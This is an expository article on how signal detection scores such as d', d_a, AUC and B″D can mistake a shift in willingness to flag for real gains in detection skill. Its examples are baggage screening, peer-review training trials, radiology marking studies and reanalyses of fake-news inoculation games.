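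Witnesses in the experiment picked the guilty suspect in 64% of simultaneous line-ups and 56% of sequential ones, and picked an innocent suspect about 7% of the time in both. The diagnosticity ratio is therefore also higher for simultaneous line-ups (about 9.5 against 7.9). When two groups have the same false alarm rate, every score in the table ranks them in the same order. The choice of score matters when hits and false alarms both go up or both go down.

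### Differences between mean ratings

Many studies of fake news ask people to rate headlines, for example from 1 (unreliable) to 7 (reliable). Researchers then subtract the mean rating for fake headlines from the mean rating for true ones. If the gap widens after a course, they conclude that people have become better at telling the two apart.

Higham and colleagues object that a rating depends both on how a headline strikes somebody and on how that person uses the scale. Higham experienced this after moving from Canada, where the average undergraduate essay got about 70%, to Britain, where 70% is a first-class mark. Higham marked the first batch of British essays far too high, then re-marked them to bring the average down to about 62%. The good essays still seemed good and the poor ones poor, but the marks for those impressions had changed.

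Higham and colleagues show that such changes don't cancel out when researchers subtract one mean from the other. In their model, true and fake headlines form two normal curves, one standard deviation apart, along an axis of how true a headline seems. A person rating headlines on a 7-point scale needs six cut-offs on that axis. A headline below the first gets a 1, one between the first and second gets a 2, and so on. Higham and colleagues keep the curves fixed and change only the cut-offs.

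If the cut-offs are one standard deviation apart and centred on the midpoint between the curves, the shares of true headlines rated 1 to 7 are 0.001, 0.021, 0.136, 0.341, 0.341, 0.136 and 0.023. The mean rating is then 4.499 for true headlines and 3.501 for fake ones, so the difference score is 0.997 (the last digits differ because of rounding). The table adds two other ways of using the scale. The cut-off positions are measured from the centre of the fake curve and reproduce the published means.

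| How the person uses the scale | Cut-offs | Mean, true | Mean, fake | Difference | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads ratings over the whole scale | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4.499 | 3.501 | 0.997 | 0.743 |
| Gives mostly low ratings | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 | 2.748 | 1.564 | 1.184 | 0.724 |
| Gives mostly 1s and 7s | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 5.090 | 2.910 | 2.180 | 0.738 |

All three people are equally good at telling true headlines from fake ones, but the person who likes extreme ratings scores more than twice as high as the person who uses the whole scale. To score 2.18 with evenly spread ratings, the person who uses the whole scale would need curves about 2.2 standard deviations apart instead of one.

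The reason is that a difference between mean ratings is a sum of H − F values. A person's mean rating is 1 plus the share of headlines that pass the first cut-off, plus the share that pass the second, and so on up to the sixth. The difference score is therefore the sum of the gaps between true and fake headlines at the six cut-offs. For the evenly spread ratings, the gaps are 0.02, 0.14, 0.34, 0.34, 0.14 and 0.02. The two outermost cut-offs add almost nothing, because nearly all headlines of both kinds fall on the same side of them. The person who gives mostly 1s and 7s has all six cut-offs close to the midpoint, where the gap is widest, so every gap is between 0.34 and 0.38.

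A course could easily have this effect. If it makes people more confident in their judgements without making the judgements any better, they will use 1 and 7 more often, and the difference score will rise.

### What the AUC does better, and where it falls short

The AUC from ratings, which is the area under the straight lines joining a person's ROC points from (0, 0) to (1, 1), is a sum of trapezoids:

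AUC = ½ Σ (Hₖ₊₁ + Hₖ)(Fₖ₊₁ − Fₖ)

The formula doesn't use the numbers on the scale, so a scale from 0 to 6 would give the same result as one from 1 to 7. In the example, the AUC varies by only 0.019 between the three ways of using the scale.

Higham and colleagues point out that the difference scores vary over 62 times as much as the AUC. That ratio exaggerates the AUC's advantage, because a difference score on a 7-point scale can be as high as 6 while the AUC only goes from 0.5 to 1. It is fairer to compare how much real learning would produce the same changes. Matching the variation in the AUC would take less than a tenth of a standard deviation of distance between the curves, while matching the variation in the difference score would take more than one standard deviation.

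The AUC still depends somewhat on the cut-offs. Two normal curves one standard deviation apart have a true AUC of 0.760, and all three people in the table score below that. The trapezoid area equals the chance that a random true headline gets a higher rating than a random fake one, with ties counted as half. When somebody gives two headlines the same rating, any difference they saw between them is lost. The AUC drops most for the person who gives mostly low ratings, because 69% of the fake headlines and 31% of the true ones get a 1.

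Fewer cut-offs produce more ties, so the shortfall grows. A yes-or-no test has only one cut-off, and the trapezoid formula reduces to (1 + H − F)/2. An AUC calculated this way is therefore H − F rescaled, and it equals the percent correct on a balanced test. Reviewer A would get 0.65 before training and 0.66 after it, although the area under A's real curve is 0.72.

### A game that seemed to improve discernment

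The problem with mean ratings also affects published results. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022), in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, asked 1,216 players of the fake-news game *Bad News* to rate the reliability of seven false or manipulative social media posts and two real news posts before and after playing. The mean rating fell from 2.58 to 2.22 for the false or manipulative posts and from 5.35 to 5.18 for the real news. The difference score rose from 2.78 to 2.96, a small but statistically significant change (p < 0.001). The researchers concluded that the game had improved players' ability to discern real news from misinformation.

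Higham and colleagues reanalysed the raw data, using a corrected version after they found errors in some of the published means. The average AUC was 0.82 before the game and 0.83 after it, not a significant change (p = 0.448). With this many players, the confidence interval includes changes of only up to about 0.02. But B″D, a measure of bias that runs from −1 to 1 and doesn't assume normal curves, rose from 0.11 to 0.25. With true news as the signal, a higher value means players called more items false. By this analysis, the game made players more suspicious of everything, and some of that suspicion showed up in the difference score as apparent skill.

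With only two real posts, each player's AUC is based on just 14 pairings of a real post with a bad one, and an oddity in either real post could affect the result for everybody. Roozenbeek and colleagues noted that only one of the two real posts got significantly lower ratings after the game. But the difference score also depends on these two posts, so this weakness is no reason to prefer it to the AUC.

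### When d' fails too

The measure d' assumes that the two evidence curves are equally wide, which is doubtful for reviewers. Some errors are glaring and others subtle, so the curve for flawed items may be wider than the curve for sound ones.

The relative widths of the sound and flawed curves affect the shape of the ROC curve. If we plot z(H) against z(F) instead of H against F, equally wide curves give a straight line with a slope of 1, and a wider flawed curve gives a flatter line. The slope, s, is the standard deviation of the sound curve divided by that of the flawed curve.

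Suppose a reviewer has a slope of 0.6 and an intercept of 1.0, so that z(H) = 1.0 + 0.6 z(F). At F = 0.05, z(F) is −1.645, z(H) is 0.013 and H is about 0.51, so d' = 0.013 + 1.645 = 1.66. If the reviewer flags more freely and F rises to 0.20, z(F) is −0.842, z(H) is 0.495 and H is 0.69, so d' = 0.495 + 0.842 = 1.34. d' has fallen by about a fifth, although the curves haven't moved and the reviewer sees exactly as well as before.

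A measure called d_a takes the slope into account:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s·z(F))

d_a is the distance between the centres of the two curves, divided by the root mean square of their standard deviations. It equals d' when s = 1. For this reviewer the term in brackets is always 1.0, so d_a is 1.21 at both false alarm rates.

The error can be big enough to make a real gain look like a loss. Suppose the course also improves the reviewer's sensitivity, raising the intercept from 1.0 to 1.2, while F goes from 0.05 to 0.20. After the course, H is 0.76 instead of the 0.69 it would have been without the gain in sensitivity, and d_a rises from 1.21 to 1.46. But d' falls from 1.66 to 1.54, so a researcher who used only d' would report that the course had done harm.

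### Airport screeners told to flag more

Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested this on 31 professional screeners at an international airport. The screeners judged 128 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a gun, a knife, a bomb or another prohibited item. Half of these items came from the airport's training system and half were new to the screeners. For two blocks, the screeners were told to decide as they would at work. For the other two, they were told to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. They also rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 10.

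The researchers left out ten screeners who hardly changed how often they rejected bags, because the analysis was meant to show how the measures change when the cut-off moves. The results for the other 21 are below. A' is a popular estimate of the AUC from a single hit rate and false alarm rate, and A_g is the trapezoid AUC from the confidence ratings. The researchers set the slope for d_a at 0.6 because earlier baggage studies had found about that value.

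| | H | F | d' | A' | d_a | A_g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar items, normal decisions | 0.79 | 0.09 | 2.25 | 0.916 | 2.03 | 0.894 |
| Familiar items, told to flag more | 0.90 | 0.25 | 2.01 | 0.899 | 2.08 | 0.906 |
| New items, normal decisions | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.63 | 0.851 | 1.28 | 0.799 |
| New items, told to flag more | 0.71 | 0.25 | 1.27 | 0.817 | 1.19 | 0.793 |

Both d' and A' fell significantly for both kinds of item, while d_a and A_g didn't change significantly for either. The formula for A' implies an ROC curve of a particular symmetrical shape, but the real curve was lopsided. Researchers often choose A' in the mistaken belief that it makes no assumptions about the curves.

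Sterchi and colleagues think the instruction did not make the screeners worse at seeing the items. Eye-tracking showed that screeners looked at the prohibited items about equally often under both instructions. They also took longer when they had to recognise every object, averaging 11 seconds instead of 7 for bags they correctly passed, and extra time should improve detection if it has any effect. The sample was small, though, and the lack of a significant change in d_a and A_g doesn't prove that they stayed the same.

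A second experiment, with 124 screeners, measured the slope directly from confidence ratings, which gave nine ROC points per person. The average slope for the 122 screeners analysed was 0.54. Sterchi and colleagues suggest that the curve for bags with prohibited items is wider because some of these items are much easier to recognise than others. The same should be true of errors in a report, but the slope may not be 0.54 there. Results from a few baggage studies suggest a slope of 1 or more. Sterchi and colleagues also expect the slope to get closer to 1 when people are bad at the task, because with a flatter line they would do worse than chance if they flagged enough items.

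For studies without ratings, they advise calculating d_a twice, with slopes of 0.5 and 1, to check whether the conclusion stays the same. For Reviewer A, it doesn't. With a slope of 1, A's sensitivity is 0.84 before and after training, but with a slope of 0.5 it rises from 0.53 to 0.86. If the slope were 0.5 and A had only moved the cut-off until F reached 0.375, A would have caught 60 of 100 flawed items instead of 70, so A may have learned something. A's sensitivity is low enough that a slope of 0.5 is probably too flat, but one hit rate and one false alarm rate from each test can't rule out a real gain.

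Unsuitable measures also produce false discoveries. *Type I error rates and power analyses for single-point sensitivity measures* (2008) reports simulations of experiments that compared two conditions using d', A', percent correct or a correlation called gamma. The false positive rate was often unacceptably high, and it was lowest when the measure suited the data. Recruiting more people makes this worse, because a spurious difference is more likely to be statistically significant in a larger study.

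Collecting ratings is the best protection. Even then, the AUC and d' can disagree about which of two conditions is better, though they usually agree. Wixted and Mickes (2018), in *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability*, distinguish how well people's responses sort the items, which the AUC measures, from how far apart the underlying evidence curves are, which d' and its variants measure. An employer choosing between courses would normally care about the responses, while a psychologist trying to explain what a course did would care about the curves.

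### Which way each score errs

The choice of score hardly matters when hits rise and false alarms don't, as with Reviewer B, but it can determine the result when both rise, which is common after a course on spotting errors. The table shows what happens to each score if sensitivity stays the same.

| Score | People flag more | People flag less |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Rises, a false gain | Falls, a false loss |
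| Percent correct | Usually rises if most items are flawed, falls if most are sound | Usually falls if most items are flawed, rises if most are sound |
| H − F, or an AUC from yes-or-no answers | Rises if they were reluctant to flag, falls if they already flagged freely | Falls if they were reluctant to flag, rises if they had flagged too freely |
| H/F | Falls, which can hide a real gain | Rises, a false gain |
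| Difference between mean ratings | Rises if the cut-offs end up closer to the midpoint between the curves, falls if they end up further away | Same as for flagging more |
| d' or A', if flawed items vary more than sound ones | Falls, which can hide a real gain | Rises, a false gain |
| d_a with too low a slope | Rises, a false gain | Falls, a false loss |
| Trapezoid AUC from ratings | Changes slightly, in either direction | Changes slightly, in either direction |

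## Measuring false alarms when errors can be anywhere in a document

All of these scores except the hit rate depend on what reviewers do with sound items. In a test made of headlines or X-ray images, the researcher decides how many sound items to include. But someone reviewing a research paper, an audit report or a computer program has no list of items to judge and simply marks whatever looks wrong. If a researcher has planted four errors in a report, the hit rate is the number found divided by four. The false alarm rate has no such denominator, because nobody knows how many sound places the reviewer could have flagged.

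The researcher could choose a unit of text and count. Suppose a ten-page report has 16 sections, 54 paragraphs and 304 sentences, and four of the sections contain one planted error each. Before a course, a reviewer finds two of the four errors and also makes three wrong flags. After the course, the same reviewer reads a similar report, finds three of its four errors and makes six wrong flags. If every wrong flag is in a different sound section, d' depends on the unit like this:

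| Unit | Sound units | F before | F after | d' before | d' after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section | 12 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Paragraph | 50 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 1.55 | 1.85 |
| Sentence | 300 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.33 | 2.73 |

The reviewer's measured gain from the course is zero if we count by section but positive if we count by sentence. The smaller the unit, the larger the gain appears. No unit is the correct one, because reviewers don't stop after every sentence to decide whether to flag it. Some errors also involve more than one place in the document, such as a total on page 4 that contradicts a total on page 9.

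Hearing researchers have had the same problem. Egan and colleagues played listeners two minutes of noise containing several faint tones at random times. The listeners pressed a key whenever they heard one, without knowing how many there would be. The researchers could count the key presses but had no direct way to divide them into hits and false alarms, so they told the listeners to be stricter in some sessions and looser in others. They then used a model of how the rate of pressing changed to estimate how detectable the tones were.

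### What planted-error trials measure

Trials of training for journal peer reviewers have used planted errors but have not measured false alarms. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed a trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) had already reported the trial's main results. The researchers disguised the origins of three published reports of randomised trials and inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each. One group of reviewers attended a one-day workshop, another received a self-taught package by post, and a control group had no training. The researchers sent everybody the first paper before the training. They sent the second paper two to three months after the training to those who had reviewed the first, and the third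 about six months later to those who had reviewed the second.

| | Control | Workshop | Self-taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in the second paper (of 9) | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Major errors found in the third paper (of 9) | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |
| Recommended rejecting the second paper | 76% | 84% | 92% |

The gains on the second paper were statistically significant, but those on the third were not after the researchers adjusted for the first review and for multiple tests. Across all groups, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The researchers concluded that short training has only a slight effect, and that editors shouldn't expect reviewers to detect most major errors.

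The trial measured how many planted errors reviewers found, how long they took, what they recommended to the editor, and the quality of their reviews, as rated by two editors. It didn't count wrong criticisms. The quality rating may reflect some of them, because it covers how well reviewers substantiate their comments, but it can't give a false alarm rate. The recommendations can't give one either, because all three papers contained serious errors, so none could be wrongly rejected.

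Random assignment makes it reasonable to credit the training with the extra errors the trained reviewers found. The groups also read the same papers, which matters because the control group found more errors in the third paper than in the second without any training. But we can't tell from the trial whether the trained reviewers were better at distinguishing flawed methods from sound ones or criticised more of everything. The groups spent about the same time on their reviews, so the trained reviewers probably didn't just work longer, but writing down a few more doubts takes little extra time.

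Reviewers may also report fewer errors than they notice. In an earlier *BMJ* experiment, the editor, Richard Smith, planted eight errors in a paper and sent it to 300 reviewers, none of whom reported more than five. One of them later wrote to Times Higher Education that they had called the paper unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if anybody wanted a longer list. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may stop once they have enough to condemn a paper, but think this would affect all groups equally. That may not be true if training changes how complete a list people write, and the *BMJ* course covered what editors want from reviewers.

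Reviewers' attitude to a paper can also change how many errors they find. Emerson and colleagues sent 210 reviewers one of two versions of a paper that differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. According to EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from an association of science editors, reviewers found more errors in the version that showed no difference. Because the versions were randomly assigned, the two groups should have been about equally skilled, which suggests that a course could raise the count just by making reviewers less charitable. In the *BMJ* trial, more than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed that its randomisation was biased, compared with less than 40% of those who didn't reject it. Noticing the flaw may have led people to reject the paper, or people who already disliked the paper may have looked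 for more flaws.

Other trials don't fill the gap. Cochrane's systematic review *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* includes evidence up to April 2022 and covers ten randomised trials, but only one provided evidence on detecting errors. In that trial, 418 reviewers found an average of 3.25 of nine errors with training and 2.7 without. These figures match those for the third paper in the *BMJ* trial, so they are probably not independent evidence.

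### One verdict for each document

Radiologists face the same difficulty, because a scan can contain any number of tumours in any position. *The FROC paradigm and visual search*, a chapter of an online book, lists four study designs, in which the radiologist gives a verdict on the whole image, points to the most suspicious place, judges each of several fixed regions, or marks as many places as they like. All four can be adapted to documents.

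The simplest method is to add clean documents and ask reviewers whether each document contains a serious error. F is then the share of clean documents that a reviewer says contain one, and the usual formulas apply. In the *BMJ* trial, 76% of the control group and 92% of the self-taught group rejected the second paper. Suppose the researchers had also sent out a clean paper, and 20% of the control group had rejected it. If the course had only made reviewers harsher, the formula for d' predicts that about 44% of the self-taught group would have rejected it. A rate well below that would have been evidence of better judgement.

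This design yields little data for the time it takes, because a reviewer may spend an hour or more on a document and give only one yes or no. It also ignores the reasons for the answer, so a reviewer who misses all four planted errors but judges the report flawed because of a correct table still scores a hit.

Asking where the error is solves the second problem. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people step-by-step solutions written by a language model, some with exactly one inserted error. For each solution, people chose the faulty step, "no error" or "I cannot determine". Depending on the layout of the solution, they reported an error in 7.7% to 20.8% of the correct solutions and identified the right step in 52.2% to 95.5% of the flawed ones. Both rates have a clear denominator, and a lucky guess is less likely to count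 as a hit, although the solutions averaged about four steps, so a random pick would still be right about a quarter of the time. But the design needs short documents with no more than one error each.

### A verdict on each part

Researchers can also divide the document into items and have the reviewer judge every one. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, did this with 119 reports of medical trials. The study covered nine items in each report, 1,071 in total, such as whether the report adequately described the randomisation and the harms, and whether the main outcome had changed since the trial was registered. Two experienced reviewers judged 421 of the items inadequate and 650 adequate.

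The researchers compared reviews by 119 early-career researchers with the journals' own peer review of the same reports. Each early-career researcher took an online course and then checked one report using a tool with questions about every part of it.

| | Inadequate parts flagged | Adequate parts flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, using the tool | 352 of 421 (84%) | 241 of 650 (37%) | 1.31 | −0.32 |
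| Usual peer review | 80 of 421 (19%) | 131 of 650 (20%) | −0.04 | 0.86 |

The trained reviewers flagged many more adequate parts than the journals' reviewers did, so they were much more willing to flag parts. But they were also better at telling inadequate parts from adequate ones. The journals' reviewers flagged both at about the same rate.

However, this didn't test training alone. The tool prompted its users about all nine parts, but the journals' reviewers weren't asked about them specifically. If a reviewer didn't mention a part, the researchers counted that as passing it, although the reviewer may never have considered it.

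A fixed list also doesn't guarantee that reviewers and researchers mean the same thing by an error. For the reporting of harms, the trained reviewers flagged 97% of the inadequate parts, but also 92% of the adequate ones. The tool counted a part as incomplete if any detail on its checklist was missing. The experienced reviewers were told to mark it down only if the gap would seriously hinder someone using the trial in a systematic review. Many of those false alarms may therefore come from this difference in standards.

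### Marks anywhere in the document

Prompting reviewers about each part changes the task, because finding where to look is often most of the work. Researchers who want to keep the search in the task can let reviewers mark whatever they like, then count the wrong flags per document. In the ten-page report example, the count went from three to six. Counting per document avoids inventing a number of sound places, but the documents need to be of similar length and difficulty. When catches and wrong flags both rise, as in the example, the two counts can't show whether the reviewer has become better at spotting errors.

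The free-response ROC (FROC) method also asks readers for a confidence rating with each mark. *Extracolonic findings*, a study of low-dose CT scans, plotted the share of abnormalities found against the average number of false marks per case at each level of confidence. The share found cannot exceed 1, but the average number of false marks has no upper limit because a reader can always make another one.

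Suppose reviewers C and D both start with the results in the example, two catches and three wrong flags, and both finish with three catches and six wrong flags. They rate each mark as certain, fairly sure or doubtful.

| | Certain marks only | Certain and fairly sure | All marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, before the course | 1 found, 1 wrong | 1 found, 2 wrong | 2 found, 3 wrong |
| C, after | 1 found, 1 wrong | 2 found, 3 wrong | 3 found, 6 wrong |
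| D, after | 2 found, 0 wrong | 3 found, 1 wrong | 3 found, 6 wrong |

If we ignore the doubtful marks C made after the course, C has two catches and three wrong flags, the same as before. C found one more error by accepting three more wrong flags. Without the doubtful marks, D still has three catches but only one wrong flag. C and D have the same total counts, so we can see only from the ratings that D's curve has moved.

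*Extracolonic findings* summarises performance with the alternative FROC, a variant that uses only the most confident false mark in each case. The area under its curve is the chance that a real error gets a higher rating than that mark, with ties counted as half and unmarked errors counted as lowest. Before the course, each reviewer's most confident wrong flag was rated certain. One planted error tied with it and the other three ranked below, so each reviewer's area was 0.5 out of 4, or 0.125. After the course, C's area is still 0.125, while D's is 0.625. These areas aren't comparable with an ordinary AUC, because someone who confidently marks passages at random would rarely land on an error and so would score close to 0, not 0.5. With only four errors, one lucky catch could change these figures a lot, so a real study would need many documents and reviewers.

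In theory, this measure should stay the same when people only change how readily they flag. *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* gives some evidence that it does. Radiologists in the study could recall as many cases as they liked, or only 15% or 10% of them. Sensitivity (here, the hit rate), specificity (1 − F) and the ordinary AUC differed significantly between these conditions, but the free-response measure didn't (p = 0.403). The share of abnormalities that the radiologists located didn't differ significantly either (p = 0.371), so the location data may instead have been too noisy to show a change.

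### When a mark is close enough

Free marking needs a rule for when a mark counts as a hit. In *Artificial intelligence software to detect small hepatic lesions on hepatobiliary-phase images*, a mark had to be within 3 mm of the centre of a liver lesion, and within three quarters of the lesion's diameter. But there is no standard distance. *On the choice of acceptance radius* (2013) called the choice subjective and said there was little guidance on it. It compared distances from under 5 pixels to over 200, using marks that 21 radiologists had made on 80 chest X-rays. *FROC curves without arbitrary scoring of marks*, a conference abstract, argues that an arbitrary distance makes the whole curve arbitrary. It proposes modelling how marks scatter around the real lesions to estimate how many marks were aimed at a lesion.

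For a document, the rule for counting a mark as a catch could be that it must be on the same page as the error, or in the same sentence, or that the reviewer must say what is wrong. The choice of rule can affect the scores more than the training does. Suppose the four planted errors are on four different pages and the rule is "same page". Somebody who writes "check this" once on each of the ten pages gets four catches and six wrong flags. That is one more catch than C or D, with the same number of wrong flags. A strict rule can instead count a real catch as a wrong flag. If D marked the right paragraph but gave a vague reason, D would lose a catch and gain a wrong flag.

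Requiring reviewers to identify the problem is usually the better rule, because researchers want to know whether reviewers understood it. Scorers can apply this rule consistently. In the *BMJ* trial, two researchers who didn't know which group a reviewer was in independently counted the major errors each review identified, and their counts agreed closely (correlation 0.91).

### Errors that nobody planted

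A flag that doesn't match a planted error may still be right. The *BMJ* researchers planted errors in real papers, which probably had other faults. If researchers count every flag outside the planted errors as a false alarm, the best reviewers may have the highest false alarm rates, because they find real errors that the researchers missed. A good course could then appear to make people flag indiscriminately.

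Suppose D is first counted as finding three of a report's four errors, with six wrong flags. An expert then checks those six flags and finds that two of them mark real errors. The report therefore has at least six errors, of which D found five, and D made four wrong flags.

In a check of this kind, Chauvin and colleagues asked the experienced reviewers to reconsider all 372 parts that they had called adequate but either kind of review had flagged. The reviewers were not told which kind had flagged each part. They changed their minds about only eight. That is reassuring, although they may have been reluctant to reverse their own earlier decisions.

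Checking only the flagged passages can also introduce a bias. Reviewers who flag more give the checkers more chances to find an unplanned error, and each one found counts in those reviewers' favour. If nobody flags an unplanned error, the checkers don't find it, so it doesn't count as a miss for anyone. Researchers can limit this bias by having the checkers also look at a random sample of unflagged passages, mixed in with the flagged ones so that the checkers can't tell which is which.

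## Fake-news games: reanalyses that disagree

Headlines are easier to use as test items than reports because they are short and researchers usually know whether they are true, so nobody has to work out how many passages without errors each one contains. Partly for this reason, psychologists have studied online games about fake news more thoroughly than most other training that might only make people flag more. They have tested tens of thousands of players, and several teams have analysed the ratings with signal detection theory and reached different conclusions.

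In *Bad News*, which takes about 15 minutes, the player becomes a publisher of fake news who must gain followers without losing all credibility. The game teaches six techniques: impersonating people, emotional language, polarisation, conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. *Go Viral!* takes about five minutes and covers three techniques used in Covid-19 misinformation. The designers call this approach "inoculation", after a 1960s theory that people exposed to a weak version of a misleading argument will resist stronger versions later, as a vaccine prepares the body for a virus. More than a million people have played *Bad News*, and the UK Cabinet Office and the World Health Organization support *Go Viral!*.

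Researchers typically have people rate the reliability of headlines from 1 to 7, play either a fake-news game or Tetris, and then rate headlines again. Some early papers focused on the fake headlines. Basol and colleagues (2020) used 18 fake headlines and 3 true ones, and didn't report the ratings of the true ones. Maertens and colleagues (2021) left the true headlines out of their main analysis. In a supplement, Maertens (2020) calls the average rating for real news unreliable because it covered so few headlines. That is a sound reason to distrust the average, but adding true headlines is a better remedy than leaving them out.

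### Going back to the raw data

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham searched 41 papers for studies of fake-news games that had ratings of both true and fake news and whose raw data they could get. Five papers qualified, with eight groups that had played a fake-news game and five that had played Tetris or nothing, 17,867 people in all. The researchers calculated an AUC and B″D for each person. A rise in B″D again means that people called more headlines false.

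The table shows nine of the thirteen groups. In the last four rows, "after" is an average over several later tests.

| Study | Game | People | AUC before | AUC after | B″D before | B″D after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019) | *Bad News* | 13,564 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| Basol and colleagues (2020) | *Bad News* | 96 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Basol and colleagues (2020) | Tetris | 102 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
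| Roozenbeek and colleagues (2020), headline set A | *Bad News* | 480 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Roozenbeek and colleagues (2020), headline set B | *Bad News* | 480 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Maertens and colleagues (2021), first experiment | *Bad News* | 58 | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
| Maertens and colleagues (2021), first experiment | Tetris | 60 | 0.87 | 0.86 | −0.21 | −0.14 |
| Basol and colleagues (2021), second study | *Go Viral!* | 151 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
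| Basol and colleagues (2021), second study | Tetris | 235 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Seven of the eight groups that played a game became significantly more inclined to call headlines false. Only one of the five control groups did. The AUC changed much less. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham then pooled the changes, measured in standard deviations:

| | With a game | Without a game | Difference |
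|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.17 (p = 0.006) | 0.09 (p = 0.473) | 0.08 (p = 0.606) |
| B″D | 0.57 (p < 0.001) | 0.16 (p = 0.025) | 0.41 (p = 0.012) |

The games made people more suspicious than the control activities did, but there was no clear sign that they made people better at telling true news from false.

The reanalysis also changes the conclusion about how long the effect lasts. Maertens and colleagues had concluded that *Bad News* helped people spot misinformation for up to 13 weeks if they took the test repeatedly. In the reanalysis, the AUC never rose, but the suspicion lasted 13 weeks. In their second experiment, the suspicion had worn off by the only follow-up test, at nine weeks.

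### How much room the pooled figures leave

The evidence that the games don't improve AUC is weaker than the paper's title (*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination…*) implies. The difference of 0.08 standard deviations has a z of 0.52, so its standard error is about 0.15 and its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.4. People's AUCs in these studies have a standard deviation of about 0.19, so the top of that range would be a rise of about 0.07, for example from 0.75 to 0.82, which would be a very good result for a 15-minute game.

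The two largest AUC effects in the set, 0.59 for *Go Viral!* and 0.46 for Tetris, also complicate the comparison. Both come from the second study by Basol and colleagues (2021), in which the AUC didn't change significantly in either group straight after the game. It rose in both groups a week later, when the researchers used new headlines. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham think, reasonably, that the new headlines were easier, but the effect sizes they give include this follow-up test.

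If we leave both out, the plain average of the remaining effects is 0.12 for the seven game groups and −0.04 for the four control groups. This calculation is rough because it gives a group of 54 people the same weight as a group of 13,564, but it suggests that the games might produce a small gain of about 0.16 standard deviations, or 0.03 in AUC, which the easier headlines partly masked.

### Headlines that nobody doubts

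The largest study in the set, by Roozenbeek and van der Linden, did find a higher AUC after the game. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham think its headlines explain this. The two true items were about Donald Trump wanting a wall on the Mexican border and Brexit. The media had covered both for years, and their average rating before the game was already 6.10 out of 7. Roozenbeek and van der Linden had made up the three fake items, such as a story that a pay dispute would delay the last season of *Game of Thrones*. These averaged 2.61, so people leaned towards disbelief but weren't certain.

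A game that made people doubt everything would have little effect on their belief in Brexit but could still lower their belief in the *Game of Thrones* story, so players would seem to have become better at telling true items from fake ones. Roozenbeek and van der Linden compared how far ratings fell for true and for fake items, which Higham and colleagues showed isn't a safe measure of sensitivity. But the objection about the Brexit and *Game of Thrones* items also applies to the AUC.

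The objection is strongest if the game moves the curves and not just the cut-offs. If players had only become stricter in their use of the scale, the AUC should have hardly changed. Suppose the game makes unfamiliar headlines look less true, while people's memory of the news keeps the familiar ones where they were. Then only the fake curve moves, and the gap between the curves widens. With normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.88 corresponds to a gap of 1.66 standard deviations and an AUC of 0.91 to a gap of 1.90. A general suspicion that shifted the unfamiliar headlines by about a quarter of a standard deviation would be enough to produce that increase.

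Basol and colleagues (2020) used more obscure true headlines, such as one about low television ratings for the Super Bowl. People rated the true headlines 7 only about 10% of the time, compared with 60% in the larger study. As the argument predicts, the AUC didn't rise significantly after *Bad News*. But that group had only 96 people, and the 95% interval for its gain runs from −0.11 to 0.29 standard deviations. This includes the larger study's gain of 0.17, so the two results may not differ.

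The two headline sets in Roozenbeek and colleagues (2020) give some support to a related idea, that suspicion spreads more easily over ambiguous headlines. Players became more suspicious of set A, where the average ratings of true and fake items were closer together (4.50 and 2.73), but not significantly more suspicious of set B (5.08 and 2.60).

### Replications with more true headlines

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reported four coordinated replications of Basol and colleagues (2020) by teams of psychology students at the University of Victoria in Canada. Each team wrote or adapted its own tweets and used 24 false and 8 true ones. After exclusions, 180 people who played *Bad News* and 173 who played Tetris remained.

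All four teams reproduced the original finding. Belief in false tweets fell more after *Bad News* than after Tetris, by between 0.56 and 1.23 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original. But across the teams, *Bad News* players' belief in true tweets fell almost as much (0.51 standard deviations) as their belief in false ones (0.58). The AUC didn't change (p = 0.85 for the difference in change between the games), while the shift towards calling tweets false was much larger after *Bad News* than after Tetris (p < 0.001).

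Judged by the false tweets alone, this was a successful replication in all four teams. Graham and colleagues are cautious, though, about concluding that the game didn't improve people's ability to tell false tweets from true ones. If the game had lowered belief in false tweets by the amount observed and had no effect on belief in true tweets, their analysis of mean ratings would have detected the difference only about half the time. In one of the four teams, belief did fall significantly more for false tweets than for true ones (p = 0.04). The analysis of AUCs gives somewhat better evidence that there was no gain, with a Bayes factor of 8.43, meaning that the data were about eight times as likely if the game made no difference to the AUC as they were under the alternative the researchers specified.

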